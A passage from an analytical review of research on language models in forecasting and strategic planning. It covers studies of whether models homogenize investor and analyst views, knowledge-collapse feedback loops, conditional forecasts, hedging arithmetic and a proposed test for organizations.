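Felin's evidence about investors is stronger. Bonelli (2025) found that venture capitalists who adopted machine learning and similar tools invested more in start-ups that resembled past successes, and less in the unusual ones that occasionally became huge. As in the earlier discussion of averages and extremes, a method can improve most decisions but miss the few that matter most. Bonelli studied investors' data tools in general, so the study doesn't show that language models have the same effect. Felin also cites Gius (2025), who found that disagreement among judges was the best predictor of a start-up's success. If that holds more widely, an investor who averages ratings loses the most useful information in them.

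In *Mean Articulation Machines*, McBride supports a milder version of the argument. Language models are sensitive to how often things appear in their training text, so they are useful for some strategic tasks and unreliable for others, especially those that require novelty.

### Replies to Felin and Holweg

Felipe Csaszar, a strategy researcher at the University of Michigan, replies in the same debate that people also learn only from the past. He argues that an AI system could find new strategies without thinking as people do, by searching through millions of combinations, by having several models criticize each other's proposals, or by connecting language models to other reasoning and prediction tools.

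Felin answers that the number of possible combinations is astronomical and most are useless, so a search needs a theory to guide it. *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (2025) shows a limited version of this problem in a comparison of people with GPT-4. The model found more of the valid analogies between business situations, while people were better at rejecting analogies between situations that only looked similar. So when a model widens the search, someone still has to choose among the results, though the study doesn't rule out that a model could learn to do this.

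Lakhani argues that breakthroughs build on earlier work. Even the Wright brothers drew on 30 years of aviation research and failure, and most innovation combines existing knowledge. Lakhani concedes that language models lack true causal reasoning, but adds that executives rarely use it either. The fair comparison is with fallible experts, such as the experienced dentists in one study who missed about 49 percent of cavities.

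In its broadest form, Felin's claim that AI cannot go beyond its training text no longer seems tenable. AI agents found a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that was not in any model's training text. That search was possible partly because a computer can check a proof quickly. Strategies are harder to check, because a new business may take years to succeed or fail, and nobody finds out what would have happened if the company had chosen a different strategy. Csaszar similarly argues that AI will learn strategy only if researchers make its results easier to verify.

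### Models that write business plans

Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, tested whether a model could write business plans that investors like. They took ten plans submitted to a European start-up accelerator, a programme that gives young companies money and advice. The accelerator had accepted five and rejected five. GPT-3.5 received each entrepreneur's description of the problem and wrote the rest of the plan, including the solution, the market and the sales strategy. The researchers corrected the spelling and grammar of the original plans, and 250 people with investment experience rated one version of each plan without knowing who had written it.

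The model's plans scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on average, and the evaluators were five percentage points more likely to recommend them for the accelerator. The whole advantage came from comparisons with plans the accelerator had rejected, which the model's versions outscored by 0.29 standard deviations. The model did about as well as the plans the accelerator had accepted.

GPT-3.5 is now old, so this result is probably a low estimate of what current models can do. But it doesn't refute Felin and Holweg. The entrepreneurs had already found the problem, which Felin and Holweg consider the most human step, and the score measures how much evaluators liked a plan, not whether the business would succeed. The researchers also didn't report whether the model's ten solutions resembled each other, or what would have happened if a hundred entrepreneurs had given it the same problem.

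### Models that judge them

In a second test, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim had GPT-3.5 score 138 plans from a start-up competition. Its scores correlated at 0.52 with the average scores of the judges, who were venture capitalists and other investors. Agreement was highest on the financial plans (0.57) and lowest on how innovative the proposal was (0.21).

The individual judges agreed with each other much less, with a reliability of 0.25. That comparison flatters the model, because averaging several judges removes much of their individual variation. Each plan had about four judges. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, two separate panels of four would have a correlation of about

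4 × 0.25 / (1 + 3 × 0.25) = 0.57

The model therefore reproduced the panel's overall view nearly as well as a second panel would have. This is useful for screening many applications, but if disagreements between judges identify the best ventures, the overall view that the model learned is less valuable than those disagreements.

Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, reached a similar result with several language models. One study used 60 business models written by AI, and the other used 60 submitted to a competition. Single evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but rankings that combined many evaluations tended to resemble those of human experts. Again, this resemblance doesn't show that either the language models or the experts were right.

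A more recent paper, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), did compare the judgments with outcomes. It used 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in late 2025. Language models and people read the same anonymous summaries and predicted which project in each pair would raise more. The researchers registered all the predictions before the results were known. The table shows how closely the predicted rankings matched the final ranking.

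| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 |
| Most of the GPT-5 family | 0.67 to 0.71 |
| Best of three MBA-trained investors | 0.45 |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 |
| Worst of the three investors | 0.04 |

Gemini put 79 percent of the pairs in the right order, compared with 67 percent for the best investor. With only 30 projects, that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.063). The managers' combined ranking is also less reliable than you would expect from the number of managers, because each judged only three pairs, which gave little more than one opinion per comparison. Still, several models did well on events that could not have been in their training text, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that models cannot make useful predictions.

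But Kickstarter is a favourable setting for language models. The amount a project raises depends on how many people like it and how much they give, so a model that has learned what most people like should predict that amount well. Felin and Holweg focus on ventures that most people would reject at first, and such ventures seldom raise much from a crowd.

The rankings of most GPT-5 models were also very similar, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. Investors who relied on them would compete for the same few projects, however good the predictions were. The strategy researcher Jay Barney and colleagues have argued on similar grounds that a tool available to everyone can't give any firm a lasting advantage. Csaszar replies that the internet was also widely available in 1995, but companies such as Amazon and Google gained their advantage by seeing its possibilities sooner than others.

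Neshenko and Ryall (2026) present a theoretical model in which AI systems make the strategic decisions for competing firms. The systems learn from feedback and adapt to each other, and they can settle into a stable pattern in which innovation stops until people introduce a new idea. This pattern is the closest thing in this literature to an entrenched official future for a whole industry, but so far it exists only in the model.

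## Do people absorb the models' views?

In Neshenko and Ryall's theory, AI systems make the companies' decisions. In most organizations people still decide, so a model can entrench a consensus there only if its users shift their views towards its answers and the shared view then becomes harder to correct. Several studies have tested whether users' views shift this way, with mixed results. There is much less evidence on whether the resulting views are harder to correct.

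### Executives and Nvidia's share price

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked about 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, describes the procedure. Participants saw a chart of the recent price, which had risen sharply, and each privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the share in small groups or to consult ChatGPT on their own. Afterwards, everyone gave a revised forecast.

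The executives who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' revised forecasts turned out to be less accurate than their original ones, and the peer groups' revised forecasts more accurate. ChatGPT users also became more likely to name a price with decimals, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence. (It may also be a sign that people copied a number from the chatbot.)

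Because participants were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that ChatGPT and peers moved the forecasts in opposite directions. It is weak evidence about accuracy, because everyone forecast the price of one share over one month. The price must have ended up below many of the forecasts, which favoured participants who had lowered theirs. If Nvidia had risen much further, the ChatGPT users would have been more accurate than the peer groups. The experiment also had no group that reconsidered the chart without ChatGPT or peers, so part of the $5.11 change may not be due to ChatGPT.

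The executives seem to have adopted the model's extrapolation of a trend. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT, which had no live market data, extrapolated Nvidia's past rise. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o extrapolated recent returns and almost never forecast a loss. A warning against this in the prompt might not have helped much. Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), a summary of a talk by Chen's co-author Clifton Green, reports that changing the prompt reduced the extrapolation only modestly, even though the models could explain the biases they were showing.

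### Forecasters with an assistant

A larger experiment, reported in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), found that AI assistance made people's forecasts more accurate. In November 2023, its 991 participants forecast six quantities for the end of the year, including the dollar's value in roubles, the number of refugees and migrants reaching Europe by sea, and the computing power of the bitcoin network. Some participants had an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo and instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Others had the same model instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, the frequencies of similar events in the past. A control group had an older, weaker model instructed not to forecast.

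The table shows the errors in standard deviations of the control group's errors. The bitcoin question is treated separately because many people seem to have confused the network's computing power with the price of a bitcoin.

| Measure | Control | Careful assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, all questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Average error without bitcoin | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
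| Error based on medians, all questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Error based on medians, without bitcoin | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Even the biased assistant reduced the average error, by 28 percent, and people with a better forecasting record gained as much as the rest. Xu et al. point out that the experiment doesn't establish why the assistants helped. Copying their forecasts can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers asked the assistants directly how many commercial flights would operate on December 31, the biased one's answer was 46 percent too high and the careful one's was 4 percent too low, yet users of the biased one made smaller errors. People may have benefited mostly from learning the rough size of an unfamiliar quantity.

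This could also explain the contrast with the executives, who could see the current share price. Over a few weeks, that price is a hard forecast to improve on, so a chatbot had little to add and could easily make their forecasts worse. Few of Schoenegger and colleagues' participants, however, would have known the computing power of the bitcoin network to within a factor of a thousand.

Schoenegger and colleagues also tested whether the assistants made the crowd's forecast worse, and found no consistent harm. But with the bitcoin question excluded (last row of the table), the biased assistant made individuals about 29 percent more accurate while nearly doubling the error based on medians. This matches the earlier example of 100 people who all consult one model. However, Schoenegger and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, and their description leaves it unclear whether they measured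 the error of the median forecast or the median of people's errors. Only the error of the median forecast would show what happened to the crowd.

It is also uncertain whether the forecasts became more alike. On all six questions, the size of people's errors varied less with either GPT-4 Turbo assistant than in the control group. The standard deviation was on average 28 percent lower with the careful assistant and 39 percent lower with the biased one. But these figures ignore the direction of the errors. If one person guesses 100 too high and another 100 too low, their errors are equally large but their forecasts are 200 apart. Some of the narrowing probably also came from fewer wild guesses, and losing those doesn't hurt a crowd's forecast. And since the control group also had a chatbot, the experiment can't show how people with AI compare with people without it.

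### Investors during ChatGPT outages

Experiments of this kind last a single sitting. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) studied a large population of users by looking at what happened to American shares during 21 unexpected ChatGPT outages. The outages occurred during trading hours in 2023 and 2024 and lasted about 100 minutes on average. For each of 2,340 shares, the study compared every five-minute interval of an outage with the same time of day on the five previous trading days. Small investors made 6.3 percent fewer trades during outages, so some of them apparently use ChatGPT when they trade.

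The study concludes that ChatGPT is a "belief homogenizer", meaning that it makes investors think alike. If so, they should disagree more when it is down. Trading volume that the usual factors can't explain rose during outages, which the study takes as a sign of disagreement. Share prices also moved together less. The strongest common movement across the market explained 17.0 percent of the variation in returns at normal times and 11.4 percent during outages. When ChatGPT was working, prices tended to fall after heavy selling by small investors and recover within days, which suggests overreaction. The recovery was weaker during outages.

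One result doesn't fit this conclusion well. Investors who share a belief should mostly be on the same side of the market, but small investors' orders were no less one-sided without ChatGPT. The only change was that the balance between buying and selling fluctuated more.

The fall in common movement may also have a simpler cause. Market-wide volatility was 27.5 percent lower during outages, and volatility specific to individual companies was 12.1 percent lower. Variance is the square of volatility, so if the market accounts for 17 percent of the variance at normal times, these changes alone would reduce its share to roughly

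0.17 × 0.725² / (0.17 × 0.725² + 0.83 × 0.879²) = 0.12

This is almost all of the observed drop, so the evidence that shares moved together less is largely the same as the evidence that the market was calmer. It would be surprising if a 6 percent fall in small investors' trading had calmed the market by more than a quarter. All 2,340 shares belong to the same market, so for this purpose the study has 21 observations, and the market may just have been quiet during several of them. He checked the results on trading activity by dropping days with major economic announcements and by looking for false effects on the day before each outage. These checks help, but with so few events they can't rule out coincidence.

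The study has no data on what investors asked ChatGPT or on which accounts used it. The other research it cites is also hard to reconcile. Cheng and colleagues (2025), who also used outages, found that ChatGPT helped small investors trade on real information. Even-Tov and colleagues (2025) found that Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT increased the correlation across holdings and made portfolios more volatile. The higher correlation could mean that investors became more alike without ChatGPT, which would be the opposite of homogenization, or only that each investor diversified less. Chang and colleagues (2023) provide the most direct sign of absorption. They found that small investors' trading became more aligned with AI assessments of the news after ChatGPT spread.

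### Analysts with more to read

AI can also make forecasts worse without passing on a view. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) studies the introduction of Mercury, an AI tool that the financial data provider FactSet added to its service in December 2023. Mercury answers questions in plain language using FactSet's databases and produces charts. The study covers 46,853 analyst reports on individual companies and compares those that cited FactSet with those that did not, before and after the launch.

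After the launch, reports that cited FactSet drew on 26 percent more sources, covered 24 percent more topics and used 21 percent more methods of analysis, relative to the other reports. But their earnings forecasts became 0.157 standard deviations less accurate relative to those of other analysts.

Xue and colleagues attribute this to overload. The loss of accuracy was concentrated among analysts who covered many companies, worked in small teams or revised several forecasts on the same day. The reports also contained more conflicting signals about earnings, the opposite of what one would expect if a model were steering everyone toward the same view. To check whether the information had become worse, Xue and colleagues trained a statistical program to predict earnings from the signals in the reports, company accounts and earlier forecasts. Its accuracy didn't fall after the launch.

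However, an overloaded analyst might also stay close to existing forecasts, which would lower the accuracy score too. The score is the median error of all analysts who covered the company in the previous 90 days minus the analyst's error, with the difference divided by the standard deviation of the errors. An analyst who repeats a typical old forecast scores about zero. The average report in the study scored 0.435 because newer forecasts draw on newer information. If analysts and the old consensus usually err in the same direction, moving about a third of the way back to that consensus would lower the score by roughly 0.157. Comparing the forecasts' distance from the consensus before and after the launch would show whether this happened.

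The study identifies reports by their citations of FactSet and doesn't show who used Mercury. The share of reports that cited FactSet rose from about a quarter to nearly half, so the two periods may not be fully comparable. The researchers did allow for differences between analysts, companies and brokers, and reports that cited rival data providers showed no similar change.

Bertomeu and colleagues (2025) studied Italy's ban on ChatGPT, and their results suggest the opposite, that AI helps analysts be more accurate. Xue and colleagues think the results differ because the studies looked at different tools. A general chatbot can save time on routine work such as summaries, while Mercury supplies more material that somebody has to check.

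### Metaculus before and after ChatGPT

Only one of the studies here tests directly whether a crowd's forecasts moved towards those of language models. In the second part of *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, whose first part measured the models' shared errors, Spiro used 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch on November 30, 2022. For each question, Spiro took the last crowd forecast before November 2022 and the first one after the start of February 2023, and fitted the equation

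change in crowd forecast = β₀ + β₁ × (outcome − old forecast) + β₂ × (models' forecast − old forecast)

The equation includes the outcome because people and models could both move towards the truth without influencing each other. If models also influenced the crowd, β₂ should be positive.

The crowd tended to move in the models' direction (a correlation of 0.20), but once Spiro controlled for the outcome, the remaining tendency was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero (β₂ = 0.023, 95 percent interval −0.027 to 0.073). On a question where the models' forecast was 40 points above the crowd's, this estimate implies that the crowd would move about 0.9 points toward the models, or about 3 at the upper end of the interval.

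This is weak evidence against absorption, because the test had 23 percent statistical power and so would have missed an effect of that size about three times in four. The published standard error implies that a study would need about 1,300 questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a β₂ of 0.023, so Spiro's estimate that about 500 would be enough for a reliable test looks too low.

A bigger problem is that the "after" forecasts come from about two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few forecasters can have been consulting it regularly. The models whose influence Spiro measured, such as GPT-4o, didn't yet exist. Metaculus also attracts experienced forecasters, who were much more accurate than these models and had little reason to defer to them. The result therefore can't rule out an influence on forecasters today, or on ordinary office workers at any time.

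Spiro's third study tested whether people's errors had come to resemble the models'. It compared the average error in five subject areas. The figures are in percentage points, and a positive number means the forecasts were too high.

| Subject | Models | People before ChatGPT | People after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | +8 | 0 | +2 |
| Geopolitics | +7 | +7 | −7 |
| Health | +12 | −2 | +17 |
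| Society | +17 | +13 | +3 |
| Technology | +25 | +25 | −8 |

The correlation between the human and model columns fell from 0.87 before ChatGPT to −0.28 afterwards. Spiro infers that the models inherited biases people already held.

The inference is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. With only five subjects, even the correlation of 0.87 just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053), and the later figure is based on 60 questions. Without technology, which had 16 questions before ChatGPT, the earlier correlation drops to about 0.55. People and models were also forecasting the same outcomes, so if unusually few of those technology questions resolved to "yes", both would appear too optimistic even if neither had learned from the other.

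If Spiro is right, the main danger may be that models confirm people's existing biases, which Spiro calls a "bias lock". Measuring only whether people move towards the models' views would miss this. For example, a forecaster who might have changed their mind after talking to a colleague could instead ask a model that learned from the same newspapers, and become more certain. None of these studies compared how users and non-users respond to contrary evidence, or checked whether people still held their revised opinions weeks later.

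### Feedback through text

A consensus could also become harder to correct because models learn from text that earlier models influenced. In the earlier election example, sharpening with a power of 2 turned an 80 percent majority for outcome A into about 94 percent. Suppose the sharpened model writes half of the next year's articles, a new model learns only from that year's articles and is sharpened in the same way, and this repeats each year. The table shows the percentage of articles that predict A if human writers keep forming their own views, with 80 percent always expecting A, and if they instead repeat the mix of predictions in the previous year's articles.

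| Year | Writers form their own views | Writers repeat what they read |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 87 | 87 |
| 2 | 89 | 92 |
| 3 | 89 | 96 |
| 5 | 89 | 99 |

The range of views soon stops narrowing if people keep thinking for themselves. Otherwise, the minority view loses about half its share every year until it has almost vanished, even if nothing has made A more likely. The outcome depends mainly on whether people keep contributing independent views, and much less on how many articles machines write.

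*RAG Collapse* (2026) makes the same distinction. In its simulations, a model's answers become less and less varied when its searches return documents it wrote itself. The paper adds that people can cause a similar collapse. A journalist might ask ChatGPT for the best films ever made and then write the article unaided. Software that detects AI-written text would not flag the article, even though the list came from the model. The next model to search for the topic would then find the list apparently confirmed by a human critic. The same problem arises when journalists all rely on Google's top results, though AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

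Andrew Peterson used the term "knowledge collapse" before the economist Daron Acemoglu and others, who have modelled related processes. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) quotes his definition, a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to people. In Peterson's model, people choose between AI, which is easy to use but favours mainstream knowledge, and other sources that take more effort. As more people choose AI, rarer knowledge drops out of circulation, and later generations may not know to look for it. Forecasts that dissent from an official future would gradually go unread in the same way.

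*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) reports that Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) derive a similar result from people's incentives. Someone who works out an answer for themselves also adds a little to shared knowledge, for instance by posting the answer online. An AI system that supplies the answer removes the reason to do that work. If people cut back their effort enough, shared knowledge can settle at a low level, and a more accurate AI system can leave society worse off.

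*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* notes that nobody has measured how strongly people cut back, and objects to the model's assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge itself. The Navier–Stokes solution makes that assumption hard to defend, at least for mathematics. The paper also cites a 25 percent fall in public knowledge sharing on the programming site Stack Overflow. That fits the theory's prediction that people will share less, but it doesn't show that the remaining answers are less varied or more often wrong.

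*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), another theoretical study, notes that a model trained on an earlier version's output can at first perform better than that version, but repeated rounds narrow what it can do. Holweg and Davenport have proposed that a similar process, which they call "knowledge decay", occurs inside companies. The Next Web (2026) cautions that their proposal combines existing evidence and that no controlled study has tested it.

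Researchers have produced the collapse in simulations and derived it in theory, but these studies don't show it happening to real forecasts. A first step toward testing this would be to follow a set of long-range questions over several years and record how many different answers appear in new articles and in each new generation of models.

### Feedback through prices

Market prices could feed a model's view back to models much faster than text. When a trader asks a model for a forecast and trades on it, the trade moves the price. Another model then takes the new price as the judgment of an independent crowd.

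This could slow down a correction even if the model has no opinion of its own. Suppose a prediction market puts an event at 40 percent when news arrives that makes it 80 percent likely. Traders who control a fifth of the money read the news and value the contract at 80 cents. The rest rely on a model that repeats yesterday's price. If each day's price is the average of these valuations, weighted by money, it is

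0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × yesterday's price

The price rises to 48 cents on the first day, 54 on the second and about 60 on the third, so it takes three days to cover half the distance to 80. It would have reached 80 at once without the model's followers. The model has made an outdated consensus last longer, though it has added no error to the market.

There is evidence for separate parts of this loop. The Federal Reserve forecasts that Good Judgment criticized show an AI system relying on market prices. On whether AI answers influence prices, Ecker and colleagues (2026), whom He cites, analysed queries to a large AI provider and found that the overall tone of its answers about a share correlated with unusual returns on the same day. But the answers may have reflected news that was moving the price anyway. The complete loop, in which a model moves a price and later models mistake that movement for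 independent confirmation, remains a hypothesis.

Mispricing also attracts informed traders, which the example leaves out. If a contract worth 80 cents trades at 48, they can profit by buying it, so they would put in more money and close the gap sooner. This correction is weaker in thinly traded markets, where there is less profit to make. It is absent inside most companies, where an employee who spots an error in the shared forecast can't bet against it.

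## Using models in strategic planning

Strategic planners have to estimate how likely various futures are, think of futures that nobody has considered, and choose what to do. Language models are more useful for some of these tasks than for others.

The evidence for using models is strongest for estimating probabilities. On short-term questions with clear answers, the best AI systems are about as accurate as the best human forecasters, and they seem to add the most on questions without an active market, which planners often ask. An article in *Asterisk* (2026), whose author runs the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, concludes that public prediction markets are good for monitoring known risks but not for detecting new ones, because a story attracts traders only once it is already big. An organization's own experts may be no better at foreseeing a break from the norm. According to *Limits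 of Prediction*, an article on the CIA's website, intelligence analysts do quite well when they extrapolate from the present but no better than chance when they forecast such a break.

Models can also widen the set of futures that planners consider if somebody asks for many answers instead of one. But Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, argues that scenario exercises are also valuable because experts and decision makers have to think through hard questions together. In his view, people who order finished scenarios from a model miss this, much like a student who has a model write an essay. Harford doesn't measure the loss, but Shell's experience fits his argument, since only about a third of its decision centres acted on the scenarios that Wack's team presented to them.

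There is least evidence on choosing a strategy. The trendslop study found that models favour the same answers, but it did not show that those answers are wrong. A strategy game allows a more direct test, because the software can play out each plan. In *CivWorldBench*, Li and colleagues had an AI player revise its plans in 36 game worlds, either alone or with another model's advice. Advice from GPT-5.6 Sol raised the player's score by 1.40 points compared with revising alone, and advice from Claude Opus 5 raised it by 1.28. Advice from Kimi K3 lowered it by 0.66, even though Kimi K3 was better at ordinary forecasting than the other two. Four advisers are too few to establish a firm pattern, but the result is a reason not to assume that the best forecaster gives the best advice.

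Some of the advice was about how much to spend on protection. In one game, Opus 5 noticed that the player had treated a possible loss as certain, and saved two cities by spending the remaining gold on a single defender. In another, Sol set back the player's research by raising taxes to pay for defences against an attack that never came.

### When a small probability decides the plan

Companies face the same kind of choice. Suppose a plan earns 100 if the future unfolds as expected and loses 500 if there is a break, while a hedged version earns 80 and loses 50. If the chance of a break is *p*, the original plan has an expected value of 100 − 600*p* and the hedged one has an expected value of 80 − 130*p*.

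| Chance of a break (%) | Original plan | Hedged plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.0 | 77.4 |
| 5 | 70.0 | 73.5 |
| 10 | 40.0 | 67.0 |

The two plans have the same expected value when the chance is 20/470, or about 4.3 percent. A company that wants the highest expected value should therefore hedge if the chance is 5 percent but not if it is 2 percent.

Accuracy scores barely reflect this difference. If the true chance is 5 percent, a forecaster who says 2 percent has an expected Brier score only 0.0009 worse than one who says 5 percent. An 80 percent chance of detecting that gap would require about 1,650 independent questions of this kind. Counting how often the events happened would require fewer, but still a few hundred. A model with an excellent record could therefore still be wrong about the one probability the plan depends on.

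The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. If the original plan would lose 1,000 in a break instead of 500, hedging is worthwhile once the probability of a break reaches about 2.1 percent.

Looking for a better plan may therefore be more useful than refining the probability. A plan that earned 95 and lost 60 would beat the original whenever the chance of a break was above 1.1 percent, and it would beat the first hedge at any chance below 60 percent, so the company would no longer need to know whether the chance was 2 or 5 percent. A model could help find such a plan by suggesting many options, and staff can usually check an option's cost more easily than a small probability.

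### Conditional forecasts

The company could also gain by learning when to hedge. Suppose there is a 15 percent chance of a new tariff, and the chance of a break is 20 percent with the tariff and about 2.35 percent without it. The overall chance of a break is still 5 percent (0.15 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.0235). But the company's expected value is 81.1 if it waits to hedge until the tariff comes in, compared with 73.5 if it hedges now. This assumes that it could still hedge in time and at the same cost.

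The 20 percent is a conditional forecast, an estimate of how likely Y is if X happens. Planners need such forecasts to judge what would follow from a scenario, which is the X.

Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions in about late 2025, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they misunderstood the idea of a conditional question. In November 2026, the experts Alexander consulted thought AI was still worse at these questions than top superforecasters, but expected gradual improvement. The institute is working on a new benchmark.

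Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Alexander's example is a forecast that the economy will be worse if the Democrats win an election. The forecast could be correct just because a bad economy helps them win. Planners need to know what an action would cause, but they can't tell from a single history what would have happened without it. In a simulation, researchers can make the change themselves and observe the result. In small pilots that they describe as demonstrations, Lee and colleagues edited saved games, for example by switching a civilization's government to a republic, and compared forecasts with what happened in the edited games.

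*CivWorldBench* reports newer results on a larger scale. Most models predicted the direction of a change's effect better than chance, but not its size. Depending on the model, 17 to 35 percent of the predictions that got the direction right were more than twice as large as the real effect. Size matters too in the hedging example, because the choice depends on whether the tariff raises the chance of a break to 3 percent or to 20 percent.

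Better background knowledge helped a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.28 for predicting the direction of effects, on a scale where chance scores 0 and full knowledge of the game's current state scores 0.92. With extra tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities, it scored 0.58, and its estimates of the effects' size became more accurate than assuming no effect. Li and colleagues drew the manual partly from 447 other game worlds, so few companies could write one like it about their own industry.

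Companies already sell forecasts of this kind. FutureSearch offers grant makers estimates of how no funding, partial funding or full funding would affect a project's outcome. It cites its forecaster's track record, but a good record on ordinary questions doesn't validate causal forecasts. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, part of its documentation, says that if the forecasts with and without a condition are nearly identical, the condition has no real bearing on the outcome. But the forecasts could also be nearly identical because the model lacked information about the connection.

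### Joining scenarios to forecasts

In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), Scoblic and Tetlock proposed combining scenarios with forecasts. Scenarios cover the distant future, but if they include every possible outcome, leaders don't know which to prepare for. Forecasts give probabilities, but only for precise questions, and even the best forecasters' predictions become hard to distinguish from guesses three to five years ahead. They suggested writing a set of short-term questions for each scenario, whose answers would indicate whether the world was moving towards it.

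Their example used four scenarios for China in 2050 from the research organization RAND. The questions for one scenario, "Triumphant China", included whether China would control a disputed island in the South China Sea by the end of 2020 and whether its economy would grow by more than 10 percent in 2023. No single answer would show whether the scenario was coming true, but if all the forecasts moved in the same direction, planners could reconsider their strategy before any of the events happened.

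The effect of one such sign depends on how much more likely it is when the scenario is coming true than when it isn't. Suppose the break in the hedging example has a 2 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 49, and a sign appears that is three times as likely before a break as otherwise. The odds become 3 to 49, or 5.8 percent, which is enough to justify the hedge. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise the chance to 15.5 percent. But if both signs have the same cause, the second adds little, just as a second model adds little when it shares the first one's errors. Estimating how much more likely a sign is before a break takes two conditional forecasts, so models that are poor at conditional forecasting will misjudge which signs matter.

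Scoblic and Tetlock's essay does not report any test of whether the method improves decisions. CSET's *Future Indices* describes a simplified version that the think tank used on its forecasting site, Foretell. CSET chose measurable quantities that bear on a broad scenario and combined the forecasts of them.

AI greatly reduces the work this method takes, since a system can update hundreds of forecasts every day. People may still need to write the questions. Good Judgment's *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions* argues that models write ambiguous questions, which superforecasters would send back for clarification. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but anyone can check a draft question by asking whether two people could disagree about how it resolved.

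### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Tiwari and colleagues' results give good support for withholding the market price from a model when the aim is a second opinion. According to the ForecastBench managers quoted by Good Judgment, GPT-4.5 submitted exactly the price in its prompt on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from that price was half a percentage point. Planners also have to keep the price out of the model's search results.

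Some experiments support using a mix of dissimilar models, though the gains are modest and mixing won't remove a bias that all the models share. Asking a model for several answers, each with a probability, produces more ideas, but planners shouldn't use those probabilities as forecasts.

Merrill and colleagues showed that asking for quantiles exposes errors that yes/no questions miss, but asking for them doesn't correct those errors. The usual quantiles also stop at the 10th and 90th percentiles, which is not far enough for a 5 percent event. Someone deciding whether to hedge would have to ask for the 2nd or 5th percentile, or for the chance of losing more than a stated amount. There is little evidence on how well calibrated models are at those extremes.

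The experiments described so far have not shown that recording one's own estimate before consulting a model limits the model's influence. Everyone in the Nvidia study did this, and the ChatGPT users still raised their forecasts. The practice does let an organization measure how far a model moves people, but only if they record numbers, because verbal estimates are ambiguous. According to Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026), Tetlock told a conference that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20 to 80 percent.

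Another proposal is to assign a dissenter, who argues against the expected future regardless of what they privately believe. The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Begin and colleagues, who gave different roles to copies of one model. The experiment did not test whether a human dissenter would change a management team's plan.

### The cost of contrarianism

Most departures from a good consensus are wrong. On ForecastBench, as Dominus found, most entries were less accurate than the market price.

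Suppose a well-calibrated market gives an event a 90 percent chance and a dissenter says 70. The market's expected Brier score is 0.09 and the dissenter's is 0.13, where lower is better. The dissenter scores better only if the event doesn't happen, which is one time in ten. But even if the true chance is 70 percent, as the dissenter says, the market will still score better seven times in ten. An organization that judges dissenters by a handful of outcomes will therefore dismiss good forecasters as well as bad ones.

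Needless hedging is also expensive. If the true chance of a break is 2 percent, the hedged plan in the example costs the company 10.6 on average.

Planners can avoid part of this drawback by keeping the consensus as their forecast and using dissenting views to challenge the plan, much as Shell's planners did with their phantom scenarios.

### A test on an organization's own forecasts

An organization can measure whether a model is moving its staff towards the consensus, and whether this does the organization any harm. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute advised researchers at the same conference to start with questions that policymakers care about, and a company could likewise start with the questions its own plans depend on.

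1. Choose questions that will resolve within a year.
2. Have staff privately record a probability for each.
3. Record the consensus forecast, and get the model's forecast without showing it the consensus.
4. Show the model's forecast to a random half of the staff, and have everyone revise their own. The other half shows how much people change their minds anyway.
5. Once the outcomes are known, compare each set of forecasts with the consensus.

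The last step uses Tiwari and colleagues' formula, with the consensus in place of the market price. *A* is again the average squared gap from the consensus. −*M*, which can be called the correction, is positive if the forecasts tend to depart from the consensus in the right direction. The added information is *M*²/*A*. These are invented results for the staff who saw the model:

| Forecasts | Typical gap from the consensus (points) | Correction | Added information (Brier scale) |
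|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 5 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |
| Staff before seeing the model | 20 | 0.0120 | 0.0036 |
| Staff after seeing the model | 10 | 0.0020 | 0.0004 |

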